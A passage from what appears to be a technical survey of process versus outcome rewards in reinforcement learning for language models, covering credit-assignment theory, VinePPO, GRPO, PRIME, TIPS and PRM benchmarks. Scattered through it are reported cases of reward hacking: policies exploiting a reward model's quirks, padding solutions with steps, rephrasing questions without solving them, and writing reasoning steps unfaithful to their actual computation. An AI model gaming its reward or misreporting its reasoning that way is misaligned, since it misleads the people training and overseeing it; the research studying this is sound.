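The gate also relies on the PRM for the prompts where the PRM is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but poorly on harder collections, where many correct solutions scored low. They compared VeriGate with the product reward on a set of hard prompts, scoring the responses with both the training PRM and a second PRM that neither method had trained on. The policy trained on the product reward averaged 0.51 on the first PRM and 0.03 on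 the second, a clear sign that it had learned the first one's quirks. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so the second PRM rated its reasoning higher, but both policies reached the correct answer on fewer than 2% of attempts.

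## Recovering credit for steps from the final outcome

Final scores can show which steps were good, even if nobody rated the steps individually, as long as the same steps appear in different combinations. Suppose a courier drives to a bridge by road 1 or road 2, then continues by road 3 or road 4, and the dispatcher records only the total time. Roads 1 and 3 take 50 minutes, roads 1 and 4 take 60, and roads 2 and 3 take 70. Road 2 is therefore 20 minutes slower than road 1, road 4 is 10 minutes slower than road 3, and the untried route along roads 2 and 4 should take 80 minutes.

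The totals don't determine the time for each road. Road 1 could take 20 minutes and road 3 could take 30, or they could take 10 and 40. The choice of route is the same either way. The main drawback is that traffic on both roads affects every total, so the dispatcher needs more trips to get estimates as precise as those from timing each road separately.

### How much data outcomes require

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this argument. Their learner has $n$ logged attempts at a task with $H$ steps. At each step, the attempt is in some state, takes an action and earns a hidden reward. The log contains only the total, $R$, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner picks the step-reward function whose totals fit the log best:

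$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

It then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and passes the data to any offline RL algorithm that expects them. For any policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. To keep the error fixed, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, so a task with twice as many steps may need eight times as much data. Methods that observe step rewards also need data in proportion to $C$, so by this measure outcomes are worse only by a power of $H$.

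The constant $C$ measures coverage one step at a time. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the logged attempts did. The older approach compared the probabilities of whole attempts, which gives far larger ratios. If the logged courier chose at random between two roads at each of 20 bridges, a policy that always takes the first road has a step-level ratio of 2 but a whole-route ratio of $2^{20}$, about a million.

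The hard part of the proof is that errors in $\hat r$ can cancel. The estimate could be 0.3 too high before the bridge and 0.3 too low after it, and every logged total would still be right. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen at a state the log visits often. Many openings lead to such a state and many endings follow it. Which ending follows depends only on the state, so the log contains many combinations of openings and endings. If the error before the state varied from one opening to another, some of the logged totals would be wrong.

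States where the errors vary must be rare in the log, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often. The proof adds these small probabilities over the steps instead of multiplying the ratios together, so the bound grows as a power of $H$ and not exponentially.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and to DPO. The bound then gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. If $V$ is 3, $e^{2V}$ is about 400. When one response nearly always wins, each comparison reveals little about the size of the reward gap between the two.

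### Where the guarantee stops

The argument relies on different attempts reaching the same state by different routes, which cannot happen in ordinary text generation. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two responses that have diverged never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level training, step-level coverage is then essentially the same as coverage of whole responses. Outcomes are still formally no worse than step rewards, because step-reward methods need the same coverage, but both guarantees now require an impossible amount of data. A reward model that treats differently worded versions of the same partial solution alike might restore some shared states, but the theorem does not cover that case.

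The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards the learner would otherwise have seen. A verifier's score isn't a sum of marks for valid reasoning. In the pen problem, solution A has three correct steps and solution C has one, yet both get a 1. The guarantee covers finding a policy with high outcome rewards, but not identifying which steps were sound from the final answers.

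The theorem also doesn't account for computation. It assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the best-fitting candidate can be found, and that the log covers every policy the algorithm might return, although a more cautious variant needs coverage of only the best policy. Jia and colleagues suggest that if step rewards work better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithms rather than the information in the data. This is a reasonable guess, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

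The result covers only fixed logs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own attempts. Under similar coverage assumptions, the number of attempts again grows with $H^3$, roughly $H$ times the number for a comparable method with step rewards. But the gap is exponential for a family of two-step tasks in which the reward depends on $d$ features. With step rewards, a learner can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while with outcomes alone the number grows exponentially in $d$. Each step's reward has a simple form, which the learner can't exploit when it sees only the total.

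The algorithm behind the positive result is also hard to run, because it has to choose step rewards and values together by solving a nested optimization problem. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler learner, which fits the rewards first and then explores, can get stuck where its attempts yield no new information. A much simpler algorithm works if every action has a predictable result, as adding a token to a text does. It fits a value function whose changes from step to step add up to the outcome.

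### Rewarding the change in expected success

The same sum gives a safe way to design step rewards. Let $V_t$ be the probability that a response ends correctly, given its first $t$ steps, when some fixed policy writes the rest. $V_0$ is the probability before the first step, and after the last step $V_T$ is simply the outcome $R$. Reward each step by how much it changed the probability, $r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$. Over the whole response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

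$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (R - V_{T-1}) = R - V_0.$$

$V_0$ depends only on the prompt, so all responses to a prompt lose the same constant. The policy with the highest average total is therefore the one with the highest average outcome, and adding a KL penalty doesn't change this.

The table applies the rule to three solutions of the pen problem, with invented probabilities and a starting value of 0.5.

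| Solution | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all correct) | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.5 |
| B (10 − 8 = 3) | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| C (4 × 2 = 6, then 10 − 6 = 2) | +0.30 | −0.75 | +0.95 | +0.5 |

The cancellation works even if the probabilities are inaccurate, because any function of the text so far can replace $V_t$, provided it equals the outcome at the end. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such differences to a reward, a technique called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Poor estimates can assign credit to the wrong steps and slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best as long as each step also receives the rewards of all later steps.

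Rewarding each step with $V_t$ itself is unsafe because padding a solution with extra steps raises the total, as it does with summed PRM scores. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the policy that maximizes such a reward falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the full reward scale. They also prove that the change in value works as a step reward no matter which policy writes the continuations. Many PRMs learn from continuation labels, which estimate $V_t$ rather than its change, so this proof gives a theoretical reason to reward the difference between a PRM's scores for successive steps, as the Delta method does.

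### The effect on noise

Step rewards of this kind change how noisy learning is. With outcome rewards, the trainer multiplies the gradient of every step by the same weight, $R - V_0$. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average square of that weight is $p(1-p)$. With step credit, the weight is $V_t - V_{t-1}$, and the expected gradient is the same if the values are the current policy's true success rates. The changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to the variance of the outcome:

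$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(V_t - V_{t-1})^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

Outcome training applies this whole amount to each step, while step credit divides it among the steps. With ten steps and a success rate of one half, dividing it reduces the average squared weight per step from 0.25 to 0.025. Gradient noise falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

That assumes the true values are known. Estimating them from $K$ continuations at each point adds at most $0.5/K$ to the squared weight. With eight continuations, the total squared weight is at most about 0.09, so around two-thirds of the original noise is removed.

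PPO's critic is supposed to estimate these values, but it may do so poorly. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that critics trained on maths problems were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. This may be why GRPO, which has no critic, loses so little by giving every token in a response the same credit.

VinePPO estimates $V_t$ without a critic. At each step of a training response, it samples continuations from the current policy and averages their outcomes. All the tokens in a step share one advantage. The trainer doesn't update the policy on the continuations themselves. The gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per step, and more continuations make it less noisy.

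Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH and GSM8K. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, and VinePPO used the settings tuned for PPO. VinePPO outperformed PPO, GRPO and DPO+, a variant of DPO that performs well on reasoning tasks. Each VinePPO update took longer, but it needed fewer updates and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also scored higher on test problems at the same training accuracy.

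The 64 responses don't include VinePPO's continuations, so running time is the fairer comparison. By the noise calculation alone, VinePPO seems to generate a lot of text for the noise it removes. Eight continuations at each of ten points contain as much text as 44 full responses, and averaging over 44 more responses would cut the noise by far more than two-thirds. But continuations only need generation, which is fast with modern software, while each extra training response also needs a gradient. VinePPO's benefit may depend on the hardware and on how many responses the trainer already has for each prompt.

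Most steps in the MATH sample changed the chance of success little or not at all, so accurate credit is close to zero for long stretches of a solution. Outcome training still raises or lowers the probability of those steps along with the rest of the solution.

### Step credit already present in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but responses in a group often begin with the same words. The update for a shared opening is then the sum of the advantages of all the responses that contain it. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this equals the update from a process reward that scores each shared stretch of text by the average outcome of the responses that continue from it.

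In the pen problem, A and C have an advantage of +1, and B and D have −1. Suppose A, B and C use identical words until the result of 4 × 2. Two of the three reach the correct final answer, so their shared opening gets an average advantage of +0.33. A and B then write 8. Only one of them finishes correctly, so the 8 gets an average of zero. C mistakenly writes 6, but the 6 gets +1 because C's final answer is correct and no other response shares the mistake. Steps do receive implicit credit in a group of four, but it is very noisy.

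The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group, as in most current software. Sullivan and Koller then looked for shared openings among responses while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths. With six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had none. The 99.8% of groups with an overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two responses that share only their first word count as overlapping. The share of tokens in common openings is better evidence, and it rose sharply as training went on and the policy's responses became more alike.

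They also describe a case where the implicit credit hurts. Three of six responses share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. Responses with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so GRPO makes that opening less likely even though it leads to the best response. Because three responses contain the opening, this effect is three times as large as it would be for text that appears in only one.

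The variant λ-GRPO divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share it. In a toy task, a small model had to find the best of 16 paths, and most paths that began with the same move as the best one carried a penalty. In one setting, the model trained with GRPO found the best path early on but had stopped choosing it by the end of training. The model trained with λ-GRPO chose it 75% of the time.

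On five maths benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO when neither used a KL penalty, and 57.4% and 53.9% when both did. Without the penalty, however, ordinary GRPO is a weak baseline, because it ended below the untrained model's 51.8%. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO without the penalty and 0.2 points lower with it. The division also changes what the update estimates, because an ordinary policy gradient should give more weight to openings that the policy writes often.

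Sullivan and Koller argue that their results cast doubt on the need for separate step rewards. Their argument is strongest for the early part of a response. After the last shared token, credit for a response's steps can come only from that response's own outcome, and in a long solution most of the text can come after that token.

### Token scores from DPO and PRIME

DPO's implicit reward also splits into parts. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $\hat r_\theta$ is a sum of token scores. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what these scores mean for the optimal policy. If only the final answer earns a reward, then for every token before the last,

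$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is the next token. Each token's score is again a change in value. The sum over a response is $R - V^*(s_0)$, and the starting value cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation.

The value here isn't the plain chance of success. It works out as

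$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

which favours the best endings within reach. With $\beta = 0.1$, an opening from which the reference model succeeds half the time has a value of 0.93, and one from which it succeeds 1% of the time still has 0.54.

In principle, comparisons of whole responses are therefore enough to learn a score for every token. But DPO's loss depends only on each response's total score, and how well the model divides that total among the tokens depends on how varied the data are. The evidence from Rafailov and colleagues is mostly qualitative. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250K and the job to a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave the altered words distinctly different scores from the rest. Searching for responses with high total probability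 also raised win rates by 10 to 15 points when the search kept five candidates, but with more candidates the summaries grew very long and got worse.

A model trained this way can serve as a PRM for another model. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, as the 2024 paper is called, trained such an implicit PRM on eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems, using only outcome labels. The simplest loss needs no pairs. If $S$ is the sum of the token scores, the loss for one response is

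$$-R\log\sigma(S) - (1-R)\log(1-\sigma(S)).$$

Adding step labels brought no further improvement in choosing among finished solutions.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use this idea during RL. Their method is called PRIME, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how it works:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a verifier marks the final answers, and the trainer keeps prompts of medium difficulty.
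2. The implicit PRM gives every token a score.
3. The trainer updates the PRM on the new outcomes with the loss above.
4. The policy update combines the token scores with the outcome rewards, each compared with the average of the other responses in the group.

The third step addresses a weakness of ordinary PRMs. Their scores grow less reliable as the policy changes, because new step labels cost too much to keep updating them. PRIME gets new labels for free from the verifier. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, PRIME scored 15.1% higher on average than the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues report that it also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. Both comparisons measure the whole training recipe. Outcome-only RL would also have improved on supervised fine-tuning, so the 15.1% is not the effect of token scores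 alone.

PRIME applies only to right-or-wrong outcomes. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) needs only a judgement of which attempt was better, because it trains its scorer on pairs of agent attempts with a DPO loss. The scorer rates whole actions.

### A step checker that explains itself

Implicit PRMs can rank solutions without being good at finding mistakes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used the ProcessBench benchmark to test how well the implicit approach finds the first mistake in a solution. They compared it with their own method, TIPS, and with *AutoPSV* (2024), which trains a verifier on outcomes and marks a step as wrong when the predicted chance of success drops sharply.

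In TIPS, a language model reads a problem and a solution, writes out its analysis, labels each step, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. GRPO rewards only the final prediction, not the step labels. But a model that checks the steps carefully is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so training reinforces careful checking.

| Checker | Labels used in training | ProcessBench score (F1) |
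|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, prompted only | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, prompted only | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct as implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct with AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
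| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | continuation labels and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |

The implicit PRM and AutoPSV did worse than asking the same model to check the steps, even with sixty times as many outcome labels as TIPS. The written analysis seems to make the difference. When Fan and colleagues had the model output its labels without analysis, training improved the step score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when the model wrote the analysis.

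The argument for the method includes a lower bound on how much information the analysis must contain about the steps. The bound equals the uncertainty about the outcome before any analysis, minus a term for wrong predictions, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which steps were right. If half the solutions are correct, the model predicts 90% of outcomes correctly and the steps fully determine the answer, the bound is about 0.53 bits. It cannot exceed one bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take up to 3.5 bits, so most of the ability to locate errors must come from what the model learned before this training.

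The results fit that reading. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which was weaker at step-by-step checking, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step score peaked early and then fell. It had probably learned a shortcut for spotting wrong answers. The gains were also smaller on tasks where agents use tools, with the 4-billion-parameter thinking model's average accuracy at finding the first error rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail on these tasks because it never looked something up, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

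Better error-finding also did little to help the thinking model choose correct answers. Given eight solutions per problem, it picked a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

### Long tasks, rare successes and lucky answers

Sampling step values takes much more compute as tasks get longer. With eight continuations per step, the sampled text equals 44 full responses for a ten-step solution and 404 for a hundred-step solution, where each response is also ten times as long. An implicit PRM avoids this sampling by scoring all the tokens in one pass, but it must divide a single outcome among more tokens as responses grow. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the resulting token scores as noisy and often poor on new data, and works with whole conversation turns instead.

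Assigning credit is harder when success is rare. If every response in a group fails, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, and PRIME's filter drops the prompt. VinePPO does little better, because at a 1% success rate, eight continuations all fail 92% of the time. If a good step doubles the rate to 2%, the trainer would need about 1,200 continuations on each side of the step to measure the difference with a standard error half its size. A checker trained on other problems can still give feedback, because its feedback doesn't depend on the policy solving this one.

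When wrong reasoning reaches a correct answer, credit based on the outcome can reward a false step, and more data can't fix this. In the earlier table, the step with the largest reward is C's "10 − 6 = 2", which is false but happened to undo a previous error. That credit is accurate as a measure of expected success, because the step turned a near-certain failure into a correct answer. With enough samples, the original error, "4 × 2 = 6", is penalized because it usually leads to a wrong answer, but the false step that undid it still gets its reward.

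Solutions like C, which reach the right answer despite errors, also mislead a checker trained on outcomes. If TIPS flags both errors in C and predicts that its answer is wrong, it gets no reward, while an analysis that misses them gets the full reward. A few lucky solutions only add noise to training, but on multiple-choice questions, where guessing often succeeds, they could be common enough to train the checker to overlook mistakes.

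## Measured effects of step rewards in multi-step tasks

A process reward model (PRM) can choose among finished responses or supply rewards during training. A PRM that chooses well may still work poorly in training, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates. Experiments on the two uses have given different results.

### Choosing among finished responses

The first large comparison found almost no difference between step and outcome labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem and used a reward model to weight the votes for each answer. The error rate was 14.8% with an outcome reward model, trained on whether final answers were correct, and 14.1% with a PRM, trained on steps that people had marked. Taking the most common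 answer without a reward model gave an error rate of 22.3%.

The outcome model apparently learned to check steps even though it was trained on final-answer labels. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers. Their design also made a tie more likely, because the PRM started as a copy of the outcome model and was then trained on only 1,560 marked solutions.

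Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and labels on 75,000 solutions. On MATH, their PRM beat the outcome model at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with that number. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting. However, the two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison in which all models trained on the same solutions. The large PRM labeled these solutions in two ways, once for each step and once for the solution as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer.

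The reward model trained on step labels was the best at choosing solutions at every dataset size, and the one trained on final-answer checks was the worst. A final-answer check accepts lucky solutions like C in the pen problem, while the large PRM's overall verdict can reject them, so the gap between the models trained on these two kinds of outcome label shows the harm done by lucky solutions. The remaining gap, between the model trained on overall verdicts and the one trained on step labels, arises because step labels mark where the first mistake is.

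The PRM's advantage held on 234 questions from recent exams. It picked a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM beat voting on calculus, chemistry, physics and the AMC maths competitions, while the outcome model beat voting only on the AMC and did worse than voting on the other three.

### PRMs outside maths

A process reward model can lose its advantage when the task differs from its training data. *VersaPRM* tests this on about 2,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and biology. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write and run code to answer questions about data files. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made up to 16 attempts at each task in DABStep, a benchmark of such questions, and the study compared methods for choosing among the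 attempts.

| Method of choosing | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B) | 31.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (72B) | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| ThinkPRM (14B) | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| GenPRM (32B) | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| The Qwen3 model judging its own attempts | 35.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.1% | 40.9% |

All the existing PRMs did worse than voting. The two maths PRMs in the table also did worse with 16 attempts than with four, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong attempt that the PRM overrates.

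Qiu and colleagues traced the failures to two kinds of error. In a *silent error*, the code runs without an error message but produces a wrong result. One agent reported saving a map with a 5.5-kilometre risk zone, but the map did not contain one, and the PRM marked the step correct. In a *grounding error*, the agent guesses something about the data, such as a column name, gets an error message and then corrects itself. The PRMs gave these steps low scores even when the final answer was right.

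The paper's own model, DataPRM, runs code to check each step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake the agent can correct and 0 for one it can't recover from. A language model labelled the training steps, and its labels matched human ones in 86% of 100 spot checks.

Most of DataPRM's lead over general PRMs seems to come from training on data-analysis steps, and running code may matter less. A version that only reasoned in text and gave no half marks still scored 38.9% with 16 attempts, well above the best existing PRM. Letting it run code over several turns raised the score to 39.8%, and adding half marks raised it to 40.9%.

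The lead over simpler methods is also small. On 78 data-analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific coding, DataPRM solved one more task than the Qwen3 model did when judging its own attempts. DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per check, compared with 7,100 for GenPRM, and voting needs no judge. The methods were compared at equal numbers of attempts, not equal compute, so voting over more attempts might close some of the gap.

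### Similar accuracy, fewer wrong steps

Final answers alone may not show what step feedback changes, so Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a solution with a correct answer contained a wrong step. They trained policies by expert iteration, a form of RL in which the model writes many solutions and learns to imitate the good ones, which are chosen by a selection rule.

| How the policy was trained | How it chose an answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
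|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with an outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

RL on final answers needed only the answer to each problem, while imitation needed a full written solution. Accuracy was similar, but the policy trained on final answers made more mistakes in its intermediate steps. When asked how many masks someone uses in two days, it correctly found six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

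The figures for wrong steps are rough, because two raters judged 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. For RL on final answers with majority voting, the rate was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is therefore too small to be meaningful. In RL, using human step labels had no measurable benefit over using an outcome model.

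Fewer wrong steps may also make unreliable answers easier for a reward model to detect. When the system that combined imitation with a PRM skipped the 30% of problems where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell by a factor of five, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For policies trained by RL on final answers, skipping the same share cut the error rate by a factor of three.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a model's written steps may not match the computation inside the network. Rewarding those steps can make them a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because the model learns to write whatever steps score well.

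*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better reasoning matters more when familiar shortcuts stop working by changing the rules of 472 maths problems. In one variant, addition came before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 equalled 20 instead of 14. On the original problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79.2% with outcome supervision and 81.1% with process supervision. With the changed rules, the scores fell to 43.6% and 73.4%. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, averaged over five runs.

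The models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule and then calculated in the usual order. Chen and colleagues argue that outcome rewards favour shortcuts that are easy to learn and good enough for the training problems, while step checks rule them out. Their proof assumes that such shortcuts exist and are easier to learn, so the evidence for their argument is mainly the experiment. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the step supervision was used in training. If the PRM had trained the policy to follow changed rules, part of the 30-point gap would come from practice on the test task.

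### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of its reasoning model R1, with rewards only for correct formatting and for answers that a program verified as correct. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the developers used no neural reward models for outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale RL, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the training pipeline.

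The developers tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

R1-Zero made large gains without a PRM, though an accurate PRM might still have added to them. DeepSeek also worried about the policy exploiting reward models that score whole responses. It used these models for open-ended requests, where it had no verifier, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer use could lead to exploitation.

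A later experiment had the same problem with process rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of responses, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Progress as judged by another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that early PRMs with automatic labels improved RL by only one or two percent over outcome rewards. They argue that these PRMs rewarded the wrong quantity, and that a step should earn credit for raising the chance that a second model, the *prover*, completes the solution correctly. They call a model that predicts this credit a *process advantage verifier*.

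During RL, they weight the update for a step $a$ that follows the text $s$ by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

The first term is the chance of success after the step if the current policy $\pi$ continues. The second is the change the step makes to the prover $\mu$'s chance of success, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$.

If the prover is the policy itself, the second term only scales the average update. The term equals $\alpha$ times the change in the policy's chance of success from before the step to after it. The chance before the step is the same whichever step follows, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. This leaves $(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}$, which gives the ordinary outcome update with a higher learning rate. The policy's own step values can make learning less noisy, as in VinePPO, but only a different prover can change the direction of the average update.

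Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If the weight included the prover's scores for all later steps, the intermediate values would cancel, and the prover would again have no effect on the average direction. With this method, shaped rewards are therefore no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. If the steps useful to the prover differ too much from those useful to the policy, training could steer the policy toward the wrong steps.

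A prover can also be too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%. For a prover that makes four attempts and keeps any correct one, the chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step's effect is easier to see. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to almost 100%. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step, so its progress scores are close to zero. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the policy learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

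In RL runs on MATH, the final accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters was more than seven points higher with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone. They also needed about a sixth as many training iterations to reach the same accuracy. The supervised 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, even though the policies soon became stronger than it.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, since a useful step can earn credit even in a failed solution. After training with outcome rewards, the smaller model solved fewer problems when allowed 64 or more attempts than it had after supervised fine-tuning. Training with progress rewards avoided this decline.

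Step-by-step search guided by progress scores was also more than eight points more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome model. The size of the compute saving is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives a factor of 1.5 to 5 and its results section gives 5 to 10.

### A small model on school maths

Step rewards also helped a much smaller model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO, using groups of five responses. A program, rather than a PRM, computes their process reward. It compares each calculation in the response with the reference solution and rewards the share of steps that match, with a penalty if the response has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also mixed this reward with an outcome reward.

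| Weight on the process reward | Weight on the outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The model scored 33.1% before training, but it had to answer without writing out any steps, so part of the improvement in every row may come from letting it reason first.

Process rewards beat outcome rewards by ten points, but a mixture with 10% process reward scored four points lower than outcome rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards gave conflicting signals. The drop could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single training run. If chance can produce a four-point difference, the ten-point gap is also less certain.

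The name "process-only" is also slightly misleading, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the final answer. The process reward therefore includes most of the outcome reward and adds partial credit, which can distinguish between five responses that all reach a wrong answer.

The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says that process rewards produced more valid reasoning. Of 45 sampled test questions, the reasoning was valid for 10 with process-only training, 18 with outcome-only training and 27 with the 90% mixture. The process-only policy also deviated most from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6 for outcome-only training. Like the policies that gained reward by adding steps, it tended to write too many, despite the length penalty. A small outcome reward seems to have prevented this while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points, although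 45 questions and one run per setting are weak evidence.

### Training agents that search

Search tasks divide naturally into steps. An agent writes a query, picks out evidence from the documents it finds, and then searches again or answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, built step-level preference pairs for such an agent with a method called ReasonRAG. GPT-4o explored a tree of possible next steps for each question, and a program scored each step by the answers that followed from it:

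$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ measures how well the answer from continuation $i$ matches the correct one, $n_i$ is the total number of steps, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.9, a correct answer would score 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five, so the score favours short searches. The team then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 13,000 pairs of alternative next steps.

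They also trained the same model with outcome rewards, following the training method of Search-R1, an earlier search agent. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Questions used | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | 5,000 | 23.9% |
| RL with outcome rewards | 5,000 | 21.3% |
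| RL with outcome rewards | 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Search-R1 | 90,000 | 32.8% |
| DPO on step pairs | 5,000 | 34.5% |

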